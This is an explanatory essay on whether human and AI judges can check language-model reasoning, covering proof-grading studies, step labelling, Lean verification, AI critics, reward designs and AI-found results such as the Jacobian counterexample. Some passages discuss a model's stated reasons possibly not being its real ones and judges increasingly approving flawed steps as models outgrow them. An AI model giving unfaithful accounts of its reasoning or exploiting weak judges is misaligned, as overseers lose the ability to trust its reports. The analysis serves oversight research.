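The theory promises less than it may seem to. A certificate makes a true claim easy to accept, but it doesn't make a false claim easy to reject. If a model writes "8,051 is prime", a judge working by hand has to look for a factor, which is the original problem again. (Computers have a fast test for primes, but most mathematical claims have no such shortcut.)

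*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) adds that checking an answer can be harder than producing one when a question has many right answers. Its example is the task of producing two graphs (sets of dots joined by lines) that differ in structure. The writer can draw two with different numbers of lines, but the judge has to be able to check any pair, including two that look almost alike. A model that writes a proof can similarly choose its approach, and the judge has to follow whichever one it uses.

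### What informal steps leave out

A chain of thought is rarely a fully written proof. A model might factorise 8,051 in four short steps, only one of which is complete as it stands:

| Step | What the judge has to supply |
|---|---|
| 8,051 is just below 90², so try a difference of two squares | An opinion on whether the idea is promising, since a suggestion is neither true nor false |
| 8,051 = 90² − 7² | Arithmetic |
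| So 8,051 = 83 × 97 | The rule $a^2 - b^2 = (a-b)(a+b)$, which the step doesn't mention |
| Neither factor can be split further | The background knowledge that 83 and 97 are prime |

Here a judge can fill the gaps in seconds. In research mathematics, filling a gap may take as much skill as writing the step, and a judge who can't fill it can't tell whether the step is wrong or just leaves out details.

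Steps that rely on background knowledge are a particular problem because a judge who doesn't know a fact may be unable to check it. In experiments with invented facts, *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that language models were better at verifying facts than at producing them, but only within a certain range of exposure to the data. It also cites earlier work that found no such advantage for one model on a set of factual questions.

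### Three judgments about one step

The step "8,051 = 90² − 7²" can raise three separate questions for a judge, and each takes a different competence.

The judge checks whether the step follows by squaring 90 and 7 and subtracting 49 from 8,100, which gives 8,051. A schoolchild who would never have found the step can do this. This is the judgment that the theory of NP describes.

Judging whether a step is worth taking requires much of the skill needed to produce it. "8,051 = 8,050 + 1" is as true as the step that writes 8,051 as a difference of squares, but it doesn't help solve the problem. To see that the difference of squares is useful, a judge must know that it factorises, or continue the solution and find out. Under OpenAI's labelling instructions, a judge who missed this would probably mark the useful step Okay instead of Great. Byrnes's objection about missing context applies to this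 judgment.

Being good at mathematics hardly helps a judge tell whether a model's stated reason for a step is the real one. Suppose the model writes that it noticed 8,051 was 49 short of a square. That may be what happened, or the model may have reproduced the factors 83 and 97 from its training data and worked backwards, since 90 is their average and 7 is half their difference. The text would be identical in both cases, so even the best mathematician couldn't tell them apart by reading it. A judge would need evidence about the model, such as whether it can do the same with numbers it is unlikely to have seen. Anyone who wants to use process supervision for oversight depends on this judgment.

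Benchmarks for proof graders mainly measure whether graders can tell if a proof's steps follow. Those that give partial credit also measure, less directly, whether graders can tell how much progress a proof makes. Neither kind tests whether the stated reasons are the real ones.

### How well people and models grade proofs

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had 13 people mark more than 5,000 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. All 13 had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. Two judges independently graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs independently with probability $p$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

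$$(1-p)^2 + p^2 = 0.904$$

This gives an error rate of about 5% per judge. Most disagreements arose because one judge overlooked an error in the proof. If judges tend to overlook the same errors, the true rate is higher.

The judges could also abstain if they lacked the expertise or found a proof too convoluted. That was sensible for building a dataset, but it means the 5% covers only proofs that judges felt able to follow. The models' output also gave little warning of failure, since only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem.

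OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with the human labels on 89.3% of a test set, almost as often as the people agreed with each other. Other studies are less encouraging, partly because they require more than a verdict of correct or incorrect. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) tested AI graders against experts' scores, from 0 to 7, for 435 AI-written proofs. A grader based on OpenAI's o3, with no reference solution or marking scheme, over-scored weak proofs (those worth 0 to 2) by an average of 1.7 points and gave strong proofs 0.8 points less than a grader that had those materials. If the better-equipped grader was right about the strong proofs, a proof worth 1 would get about 2.7 and a proof worth 6 about 5.2, halving the difference between them.

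Reference solutions made almost no difference to most of the stronger graders that Dekoninck and colleagues tested. This is consistent with Ma and colleagues' result if a grader can often tell whether a proof is valid without a reference solution, but needs one to tell how much progress a failed proof has made. Ma and colleagues suspect that their unaided grader couldn't judge progress. But their marking schemes helped more than the reference solutions did, so some of the improvement may come from showing the grader how the experts award points.

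Even with both kinds of material, their best grader sometimes rewarded proofs that used elaborate frameworks, such as a custom transformation, although the central claims were false. It also treated some fatal errors as small gaps in justification, and it marked down correct proofs for early missteps or for not justifying tiny details.

Over-grading was worse on university mathematics. *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven AI judges with 48 experts on proofs for 272 problems. GPT-5.2 Pro, the best judge overall, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of these proofs. DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6% of them, and also failed 12.3% of the proofs that the experts had passed.

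The direction of the errors varied by field. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs in combinatorics 0.36 higher than the experts did, while DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs in complex analysis about 0.15 lower. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute the low scores to differences in background knowledge, since experts accept standard steps that a proof leaves implicit, while the AI judges marked proofs down for omitting them. That would mean the judges were rejecting valid steps. But the models' proofs in complex analysis were mostly good, so there was little room to over-score them, whereas many of the combinatorics proofs were bad.

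In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to six olympiad problems and asked newer models to grade the 48 resulting proofs out of 7. With a reference solution and marking scheme, Kimi-K2.5 over-graded by an average of 2.24 points, Qwen3.5-27B by 1.73 and Gemini-3-Pro-Preview by 1.35. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, given the same materials, under-graded by an average of 0.69.

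A judge can also identify a student's key error and still give too many marks, as happened in two case studies in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares AI judges with experts. The paper attributes this more to how the judge turned its findings into a score than to its ability to find errors. Better instructions might fix this, but they can't help a judge that never noticed the error.

### Step labels on olympiad problems

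Whole-proof grades don't show which steps a judge would have rewarded. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematical experts label 1,860 steps from solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent olympiad problems. The experts marked a step wrong if it contained an error, lacked a needed justification or built on an earlier mistake.

The labelling was slow even for experts with official solutions, mathematical software and AI tools. Grading one solution took 90 minutes on average, and reviewing the grades took another 63. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad also get an average of 90 minutes per problem, although many of them fail to solve it. Checking a solution may need less insight than producing one, but it didn't take people less time here. Gemini took up to 15 minutes to write a solution.

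AI judges then labelled the same steps. Since 58% of the steps were correct, a judge that approved everything would be right in 58% of its approvals. The last column below, calculated from the published rates, shows how much better each judge did.

| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Share of approved steps that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 85% |
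| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 61% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 60% |

The weak judges rejected almost no correct steps, so a model trained on their labels would keep nearly all its valid methods. But their approval was almost no evidence that a step was correct. A process reward model with 72 billion parameters had a similar problem, catching only 22% of wrong steps.

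Two examples show why errors are hard to catch. In one solution, Gemini stated a general result but proved it for only one input, and an AI judge accepted the step without mentioning the gap. In another, Claude split a proof into cases and left one out, and the same judge accepted that too. A judge has to think of a missing case to notice it, which is part of producing the proof.

### Whether a judge must be able to solve the problem

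Pandit and colleagues tested whether checking is easier than solving by having each of the three models judge its own solutions. For each solution, they compared the share of steps the model had solved correctly with the share it later labelled correctly. The second share was nearly always higher, so they conclude that a judge may not need to be as powerful as the model it checks.

The comparison is a weak test, however, because a model can label as many steps correctly as it produces just by approving everything. If it gets six of ten steps right and then approves all ten without checking them, both shares are 60%. A higher share for labelling shows only that the model rejected more wrong steps than correct ones. Pandit and colleagues also observe that the judges' ranking roughly follows their ability to solve hard problems, and suggest that judging may require some minimum level of that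 ability.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues examined the relationship in more detail in *Variation in Verification* (2025). Fifteen language models attempted thousands of problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, then judged one another's solutions. A solution counted as correct if its final answer was correct. A judge's score was the average of the share of correct solutions it accepted and the share of incorrect ones it rejected, so guessing would score 50%.

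Across all the problems, better solvers were better judges, but the pattern changed with difficulty:

- On problems of medium difficulty, judging accuracy rose with solving ability in nearly a straight line.
- On easy problems, it rose steeply once a judge could solve about 90% of them itself.
- On hard maths problems, which the models solved only 10% to 30% of the time on average, it levelled off at about 65%. Better solvers gained little.
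- On hard verbal reasoning problems, it had no clear relationship to solving ability, and judges did worse than guessing.

The correlation doesn't prove that judges need to be able to solve the problem, because larger models tend to be better at both solving and judging. Comparing the same judge on questions it can and can't answer gives stronger evidence. Zhou and colleagues report that Krumdick and colleagues (2025) found a significant difference in a judge's performance between the two. *LiveBench* (2024) concluded from a preliminary test that language models can't accurately judge answers to hard maths and logic questions. It made an exception for problems that are hard to solve but easy to check.

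Zhou and colleagues also found that the judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. On hard problems, when a judge rejected a correct solution, its own attempt contained a mistake 39.1% of the time. A judge that works this way has to produce a solution, so it doesn't benefit from checking being easier than solving. Part of the link between solving and judging ability may therefore come from this poor method of judging, and a judge that tested each step directly might depend less on its ability to solve the problem.

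A model that can produce a piece of reasoning can still be poor at checking it. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, three of four models were least accurate when they judged their own proofs. For example, o3 correctly judged 76.9% of its own proofs and 87.8% of those by a Qwen model. The test set had only 292 proofs, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but a judge with the same skills as the writer may well miss the same mistakes.

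### When the model overtakes its judge

As a model improves past its judge, it attempts harder problems and makes subtler mistakes. Zhou and colleagues measured the effects of these two changes separately. Judges rejected more correct solutions when the problems were harder, and caught fewer wrong ones when stronger models wrote them. The judge Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Strong models' wrong solutions look sound because they build consistently on an early mistake, whereas weak models tend to contradict themselves.

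Suppose that half of a model's solutions are right and the judge accepts 95% of the right ones (an invented figure). If the judge catches 68% of the wrong ones, about 75% of the solutions it approves are right. If it catches 17%, about 53% are right, barely more than the original 50%.

This gives some support to the idea that judges shift from rejecting valid steps to approving invalid ones as the gap grows. If they do, process supervision would no longer stop a model from using unfamiliar methods, because the judge would approve nearly everything. But the few remaining rejections would teach the model to avoid only the errors the judge can see, and the developer would have steadily less reason to trust an approved step.

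Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions to the olympiad problems but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's, although more of GPT-5's solutions were fully correct. The gap may exist because Gemini is slightly weaker than GPT-5 at these problems, or just because it is biased toward its own style of writing.

What a judge does when unsure also affects which error is more common. OpenAI's labellers had to mark a step Bad if they needed pencil and paper to check it, so harder steps would make them more likely to reject valid steps. Most AI judges in these studies seem instead to approve a step unless they find something wrong. Developers can make them stricter. The system in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every check. If one check catches a fatal error 30% of the time, eight independent checks catch it 94% of the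 time. But if one check wrongly rejects 5% of valid proofs, eight reject 34%, so a strict rule like this reduces over-crediting but again limits valid reasoning.

None of these studies tracks a single judge as a model becomes more capable than it during training. Most of them compare AI judges with human experts who could still decide which proofs were right, and Zhou and colleagues relied on known final answers. They therefore show what happens when a weaker AI judges a stronger one on problems that people already understand. It remains untested whether expert human judges would also start to give too much credit. *The Open Proof Corpus* would also have excluded proofs too convoluted for any available judge, because judges could abstain from grading them.

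## What helps a judge follow reasoning beyond their own

When a judge can't follow a model's reasoning, software can check the steps, or a second AI can point out errors. A developer can train a judge on problems that people understand, then use it on problems they don't. AI systems solved several famous mathematical problems in 2026, so experts have also had practice deciding whether to believe reasoning that no person produced.

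### Letting software check every step

The factorisation of 8,051 depends on one piece of arithmetic, which looks like this in Lean:

`example : (90 : ℤ)^2 - 7^2 = 83 * 97 := by norm_num`

The part before `:=` is the statement. The tactic `norm_num` does the arithmetic and builds a proof from Lean's basic rules, and a small core program called the kernel checks that proof. If someone changes 97 to 98, Lean reports an error.

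Because the kernel applies the same fixed rules to every inference, it accepts valid steps however strange they look. A proof that reached 83 × 97 through a long, roundabout geometric argument would pass too. Lean can still reject a true step if the proof leaves a gap that the tactic can't fill, but the model can fix this by writing the step out in more detail. Lean also accepts true steps that don't advance the proof, such as 8,051 = 8,050 + 1, so passing its check doesn't show that a step is worth taking.

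Lean doesn't check that the formal statement means what its author intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c, n \text{ with } n \ge 3, \quad a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so $a = b = c = 0$ makes the statement false. A false statement is usually easy to notice because no proof of it will compile, but a true statement that is weaker than intended is harder to notice because a model can prove it.

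Checking a statement can take a lot of work. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom Math formalised in October 2026, needs about 5,600 lines of definitions just to state. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, he found about 38 where the code didn't even state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI had never claimed that it did.)

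He recommends asking four questions about AI-written Lean code:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the stated theorem?
- Does it depend on a bug in Lean's kernel?

Even compiling a proof can be difficult. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. He succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

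Some arguments that are easy on paper are hard to formalise. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes a short proof about randomised algorithms. Claude could formalise the probability argument, which is the part people find difficult. But the proof also requires that a computer can quickly combine some strings of bits with two simple operations. Fortnow had thought this too obvious to mention, yet it is very complicated to prove in Lean. He added that OpenAI had since released a Lean proof of a harder result in the same area, so this obstacle may not last.

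Outside mathematics and some kinds of software, a more basic obstacle is that no list of axioms settles questions such as whether a medical trial was biased or whether an aeroplane designer should ask a supplier how it tempers its bolts. A model could translate such reasoning into logic, but someone would still have to judge the premises, which are usually what people disagree about.

### AI critics

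A critic is a model that reads work and points out possible errors. The human judge then has to assess a specific possible error instead of searching for one. For example, a judge may not notice that a proof leaves out a case, but can usually confirm it once the critic identifies the missing case.

Debate between models has made human judges more accurate in experiments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. The models could support their claims with quotations that software had checked against the story. Someone judging unfamiliar reasoning often has no such source to rely on.

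In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic model to find bugs in code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

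The form of the help matters too. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. People relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when they saw only the evidence it had found.

False alarms become a bigger problem as the model improves. On the olympiad solutions that Pandit and colleagues had experts label, GPT-5 caught 78.7% of wrong steps and wrongly flagged 5.6% of correct ones. If those two rates stayed the same, the value of a flag would depend on how many steps were wrong:

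| Share of steps that are wrong | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 42%, as in that study | 91% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 2% | 22% |

If a model gets 98% of its steps right, nearly four in five of the critic's flags would be false alarms. A judge who understands the step can dismiss a false alarm, but one who doesn't may defer to the critic and reject a correct step. Critics therefore help most with errors that a judge can recognise once someone points them out, and much less with steps the judge can't follow.

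Mathematicians already use AI to look for errors in long proofs. In November 2026, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). No human referee could have read 940 pages that quickly, though experts still had to decide whether the problems were real.

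### Judges trained on easier problems

People can label steps reliably only on problems they understand. Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested whether a judge trained on such problems also works on harder ones. They trained reward models as judges on the three easier levels of the MATH collection and used them to score solutions to the two hardest levels. On 500 test problems from all five levels, a 7-billion-parameter model trained against such a judge got 34.0% right, and a 34-billion-parameter model got 52.5% right when the judge picked the best of 1,024 solutions. These figures overstate success on the hard problems because they include the easier ones.

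The method can work because hard problems often contain easy steps. A judge that learned to check algebra in a five-line solution can check the same algebra in a fifty-line one.

Later tests suggest that as problems get harder, judges remain better at accepting correct work than at finding errors. The PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on human labels for MATH problems still accepted most correct olympiad solutions, but it found the first error in only about a third of flawed ones. DeepSeek trained its proof verifier on labels from the verifier's own repeated checks, a method that lets a judge keep up with a model for longer. But if all the checks miss the same kind of error, the next verifier learns to miss it too.

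Training a judge on easy problems works least well when hard problems require kinds of steps that never appear in easy ones, and these are the steps that critics of process supervision worry about. Developers also can't directly measure the judge's accuracy on problems that nobody understands. They can test it on moderately hard problems and hope the trend continues.

### The unit distance disproof

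In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives slightly more than $n$ pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ the number of pairs is below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ for large enough $n$. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture.

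Nine mathematicians responded with a simplified proof and individual comments, which Alon, Bloom and colleagues published as *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. In one explicit version, $\varepsilon$ is about $6 \times 10^{-38}$, which is still enough to disprove the conjecture.

Not all of the nine checked the proof in detail. OpenAI had asked Daniel Litt to check it because he knew some of the number theory, and he soon convinced himself that it was right. Timothy Gowers writes that he doesn't have the background to assess it in detail.

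Experts could follow the steps because most of the tools were already in the literature. The choice of direction was much less obvious. Gowers had thought a little about the problem, but it had never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. Thomas Bloom adds that a mathematician would have had to spend a long time generalising Erdős's grid to more complicated number systems. He notes in a footnote that someone might start on this approach and then dismiss it, thinking "this can never work".

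A number theorist scoring this proof line by line would probably have approved the deductions, but might well have given a low score to the decision to look for a counterexample in these number systems, even though everything else depended on it. The case therefore gives some support to critics of process supervision, but only when judges score whether a step is promising. A judge who scored only each step's validity would have had little reason to reject the proof.

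Gowers suggests a way to measure how far a proof is beyond the experts. He imagines giving them the shortest set of hints that would let them reconstruct it. If the hints take $k$ bits to write down and the experts then need time $t$, a rough measure of difficulty is

$$2^k + t$$

The hints count as $2^k$ because experts without them could try all $2^k$ possible sequences of that length. For this proof, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, the second to generalise the best known construction, and the third to use a sequence of number systems of increasing degree. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short, though he admits he is speculating wildly. A proof like this is easy to follow once someone has found the direction, even if experts failed to find it for 80 years.

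The mathematicians also saw some of the model's chain of thought, but it didn't explain all of the model's choices. The model built its number systems in layers of degree three, although layers of degree two are slightly simpler to write down. One line of the reasoning mentions possible "nuisances" with degree two, but Alon and colleagues say the reason for the choice is unclear. They could confirm that the proof worked without knowing why the model chose degree three.

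### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomials. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space near each point. If it is never zero, the map can be undone locally, meaning that nearby points never land on the same spot. The conjecture was that the map could then be undone everywhere. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with Claude Fable:

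$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}$$

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$, $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ all go to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. Anyone who knows school algebra can check this. For the second point, the last line gives $2 + \tfrac92 - \tfrac{13}{2} = 0$. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map in Isabelle, another proof checker, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

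In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao says the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. By his count, a typical map of the same degree would need roughly 1,300 terms to cancel.

Mathematicians explained the map only afterwards. Tao starts with the fact that a cubic polynomial with three different roots splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, one for each root that can go into the linear factor. Multiplying the factors therefore sends three pairs to the same cubic. But a slight change to a pair moves the root of the linear factor only slightly, so it is still possible to tell which root it is. This map can be undone locally but not globally. The last part of the construction restricts the map to a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao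 can verify that this works, but he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation of why.

A judge can check the counterexample, like the factors of 8,051, with almost none of the skill needed to find it. But this test covers only the final answer. A judge reading the model's work halfway through would have had no such test, and might have rejected an approach that needed so many terms to cancel.

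### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The problem 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true or false for $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every choice takes up to $2^n$ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis said that every algorithm needs time $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c > 0$. OpenAI's refutation in October 2026 gave an algorithm whose running time is, apart from a smaller factor,

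$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

As $n$ grows, the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of $n$, so no fixed $c$ works.

Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version of the program with this running time tries every possibility on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input large enough to show an improvement, so a judge can't confirm the claim by running the program and has to rely on the argument. Szeider also checked OpenAI's Lean statement and found that it correctly expressed the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

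OpenAI announced the result on 26 October. Two days later, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow pointed to follow-up proofs in which Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali aimed for simplicity instead of the best bound. He recommended O'Donnell's version to anyone who wanted to understand the argument.

In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reproduces their statement that the main ideas were their own but that they had used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem and explore constructions. So people did simplify the AI's argument, but in this case with a lot of help from AI.

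Rewriting a proof may help a judge understand it more than checking every line. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls working through a difficult manuscript as a student until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser asked for the proof's intuition, he "had nothing". He understood the result only years later, after he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

### Yang–Mills and the Riemann hypothesis

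In October 2026 OpenAI also announced a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. A committee of five experts reviewed the proof and accepted it in November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that, for a problem like this, a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and the hard part is finding out whether it proves the announced theorem.

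The committee found two problems that Lean would not have detected. The formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. The proof also didn't properly credit the earlier work it relied on.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows that people can check a proof well before they understand it. The hypothesis is that certain values connected with the prime numbers all lie on a single line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Alpöge, who worked with Claude, released a four-page note and Lean code but no paper. The groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the result the next day.

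Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes their statement of "full confidence" in the proof. A written version runs to about 60,000 pages, which would take more than eight years to read at 20 pages a day.

This fits gwern's prediction that people won't be able to fully follow a faithful record of superhuman work. It also shows that they can know the work is correct without following it, if the work is formal and they can check the statement.

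### From expert review to training labels

Experts gave these results far more attention than any step gets during training. OpenAI's labelling instructions allowed about 30 seconds to verify a good step. The experts in Pandit and colleagues' study needed just over two and a half hours to check each olympiad solution. At that rate, checking the 5.3 million chains of thought from DeepSeek's R1-Zero run would take about 13.6 million hours, or a year's work for 6,800 people.

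Even finished proofs can arrive faster than experts can read them. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on one day in October 2026. Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (2026) that they cover fewer than 10% of the problems OpenAI had given its AI. OpenAI later retracted three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, and none of the three had come with Lean code.

The experts also mostly read polished proofs. A model produced the unit distance proof in one attempt, but people then used OpenAI's coding system Codex to improve the explanation before the mathematicians wrote about it. A step judge during training would have to read work in progress, including false starts and half-finished calculations, and score the promising ideas before anyone knew where they led.

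These successes also do not settle whether step approval limits a model. The mathematicians examined the proofs, not the training methods. Without knowing whether the developers used answer rewards, step rewards or both, nobody can tell whether a judge's approval helped or hindered the discoveries.

Lean comes closest to making this kind of checking practical for training. Once an expert has confirmed the formal statement of a problem, Lean can check every attempted proof, so the expert's time depends on the number of problems instead of the number of steps. Forecasts, research plans and policy proposals have no such formal statement, so a developer who wants step labels for them has to rely on critics and on judges trained on easier work.

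## Whether supervising only some steps keeps the benefit and avoids the cost

A developer can choose an option between rewarding every approved step and rewarding none, such as hybrid rewards or selective schemes, which score only certain steps. On maths problems with checkable answers, several such designs have beaten answer-only training while giving the judge little power over methods that reach the right answer. But they keep much less of the oversight that process supervision provides, because a reward that protects any method that reaches the right answer also protects cheating that does so.

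### Adding step scores to the outcome

The simplest hybrid reward adds the average step score, multiplied by a weight $w$, to the outcome:

$$R = c + w \times \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T}{T}$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the earlier ten-step example, the familiar route was right half the time and its steps had an average approval of 0.98. The wholly new route was right 90% of the time, with an average approval of 0.85. The new route earns more as long as

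$$0.90 + 0.85w > 0.50 + 0.98w$$

or $0.4 > 0.13w$, which holds for any $w$ below about 3. A developer could therefore weight the judge's opinion up to three times as heavily as the right answer without steering the model away from the new route.

The limit on $w$ is lower for smaller improvements. If the new route were right 55% of the time, it would win only for $w$ below about 0.38. Adding up the step scores instead of averaging them also lowers the limit, because the judge's total penalty then grows with the length of the solution. For the route that is right 90% of the time, the limit falls to 0.31 over ten steps and to 0.03 over a hundred.

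Even a tiny weight $w$ on the step scores can matter when a model's attempts at a problem all succeed or all fail. Suppose 16 attempts succeed, eight by a familiar method and eight by a new one, and the judge scores the familiar steps higher. The outcomes are the same, so only the step scores differ. DeepSeek's algorithm measures each score in standard deviations from the group's average, so it would give the familiar attempts +1 and the new ones −1 however small $w$ was. On problems the model can already solve both ways, the judge's preference would count as much as the difference between right and wrong answers does on other problems.

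In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a weighted average of this kind on three Qwen models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Across eight maths benchmarks, the models scored 1.4 to 3.1 points lower than models trained on outcomes alone. One likely reason is that the average gives each solution a single number, so it can't separate the sound steps in a failed attempt from the mistakes.

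### Letting the outcome govern the step scores

PROGRS, a method that Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, treats step scores differently for right and wrong answers. If $S_i$ is the PRM's score for attempt $i$, the credit for that attempt is

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + w \times \begin{cases} S_i & \text{if the answer is right} \\ S_i - \bar{S}_{\text{wrong}} & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

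The first term compares the attempt's outcome with those of the rest of its group, and $\bar{S}_{\text{wrong}}$ is the average PRM score of the wrong attempts at the same problem. Subtracting this average gives the wrong attempts no net bonus, but those with higher scores still rank above those with lower scores.

In one example, the model had to find the largest value of

$$\frac{wx+xy+yz}{w^2+x^2+y^2+z^2}$$

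for positive numbers. It assumed that all four numbers were equal and answered 3/4, but the true maximum is $(1+\sqrt5)/4$, or about 0.81. The argument read well and the PRM gave it 0.736. The wrong attempts at this problem averaged 0.643, so the polished mistake earned a bonus of only 0.093.

The subtraction made a large difference. The team trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and tested it on 500 MATH problems:

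| Training | Attempts per problem in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 8 | 68.4% |
| Outcome only | 16 | 69.7% |
| PROGRS | 8 | 74.9% |
| PROGRS without the subtraction | 8 | 67.8% |

The PRM in this experiment had 7 billion parameters, nearly five times as many as the model being trained. When the team used the same PRM to train a 7-billion-parameter model, PROGRS beat the better outcome-only version on MATH, 81.5% to 77.3%, but lost to it on the 2023 AMC competition, 57.0% to 66.0%. The advantage may shrink when the model is closer in size to the PRM.

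PROGRS does a lot to protect a more accurate method. In the ten-step example, the average bonus from right answers is $0.5 \times 0.98 = 0.49$ for the familiar route and $0.9 \times 0.85 = 0.77$ for the new one, so training favours the new route at any weight. (If wrong attempts get the same step scores as right ones, their bonuses change these figures by only about 0.01.) But if two routes are equally accurate, training still favours the one the PRM scores higher.

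One component of PROGRS could penalize unfamiliar steps. It groups steps in threes and lowers a group's score when the scores within it vary. A group with scores of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80 keeps its average of 0.80, but a group with scores of 0.95, 0.50 and 0.95 drops to about 0.60 despite having the same average. A single surprising step in a conventional solution would produce that pattern. Yet removing the component lowered accuracy on MATH to 71.8%. On these problems, a sudden drop in the score probably signaled a mistake more often than a new idea.

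### Keeping the sound beginning of a failed attempt

Liu, Yu and colleagues gave the PRM a narrower job in their own method, VPPO. It looks only at attempts with wrong answers, and it only has to find the first error. Before the training algorithm compares attempts, each part of the text gets

$$\begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0.5 & \text{if the answer is wrong but the text comes before the first error} \\ 0 & \text{for the rest of a wrong attempt} \end{cases}$$

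The algorithm then subtracts the group's average. Suppose one of four attempts is right and the other three each go wrong a third of the way through. The average is 0.375, so the right attempt gets +0.625, the sound beginnings of the other three get +0.125, and everything after their first errors gets −0.375.

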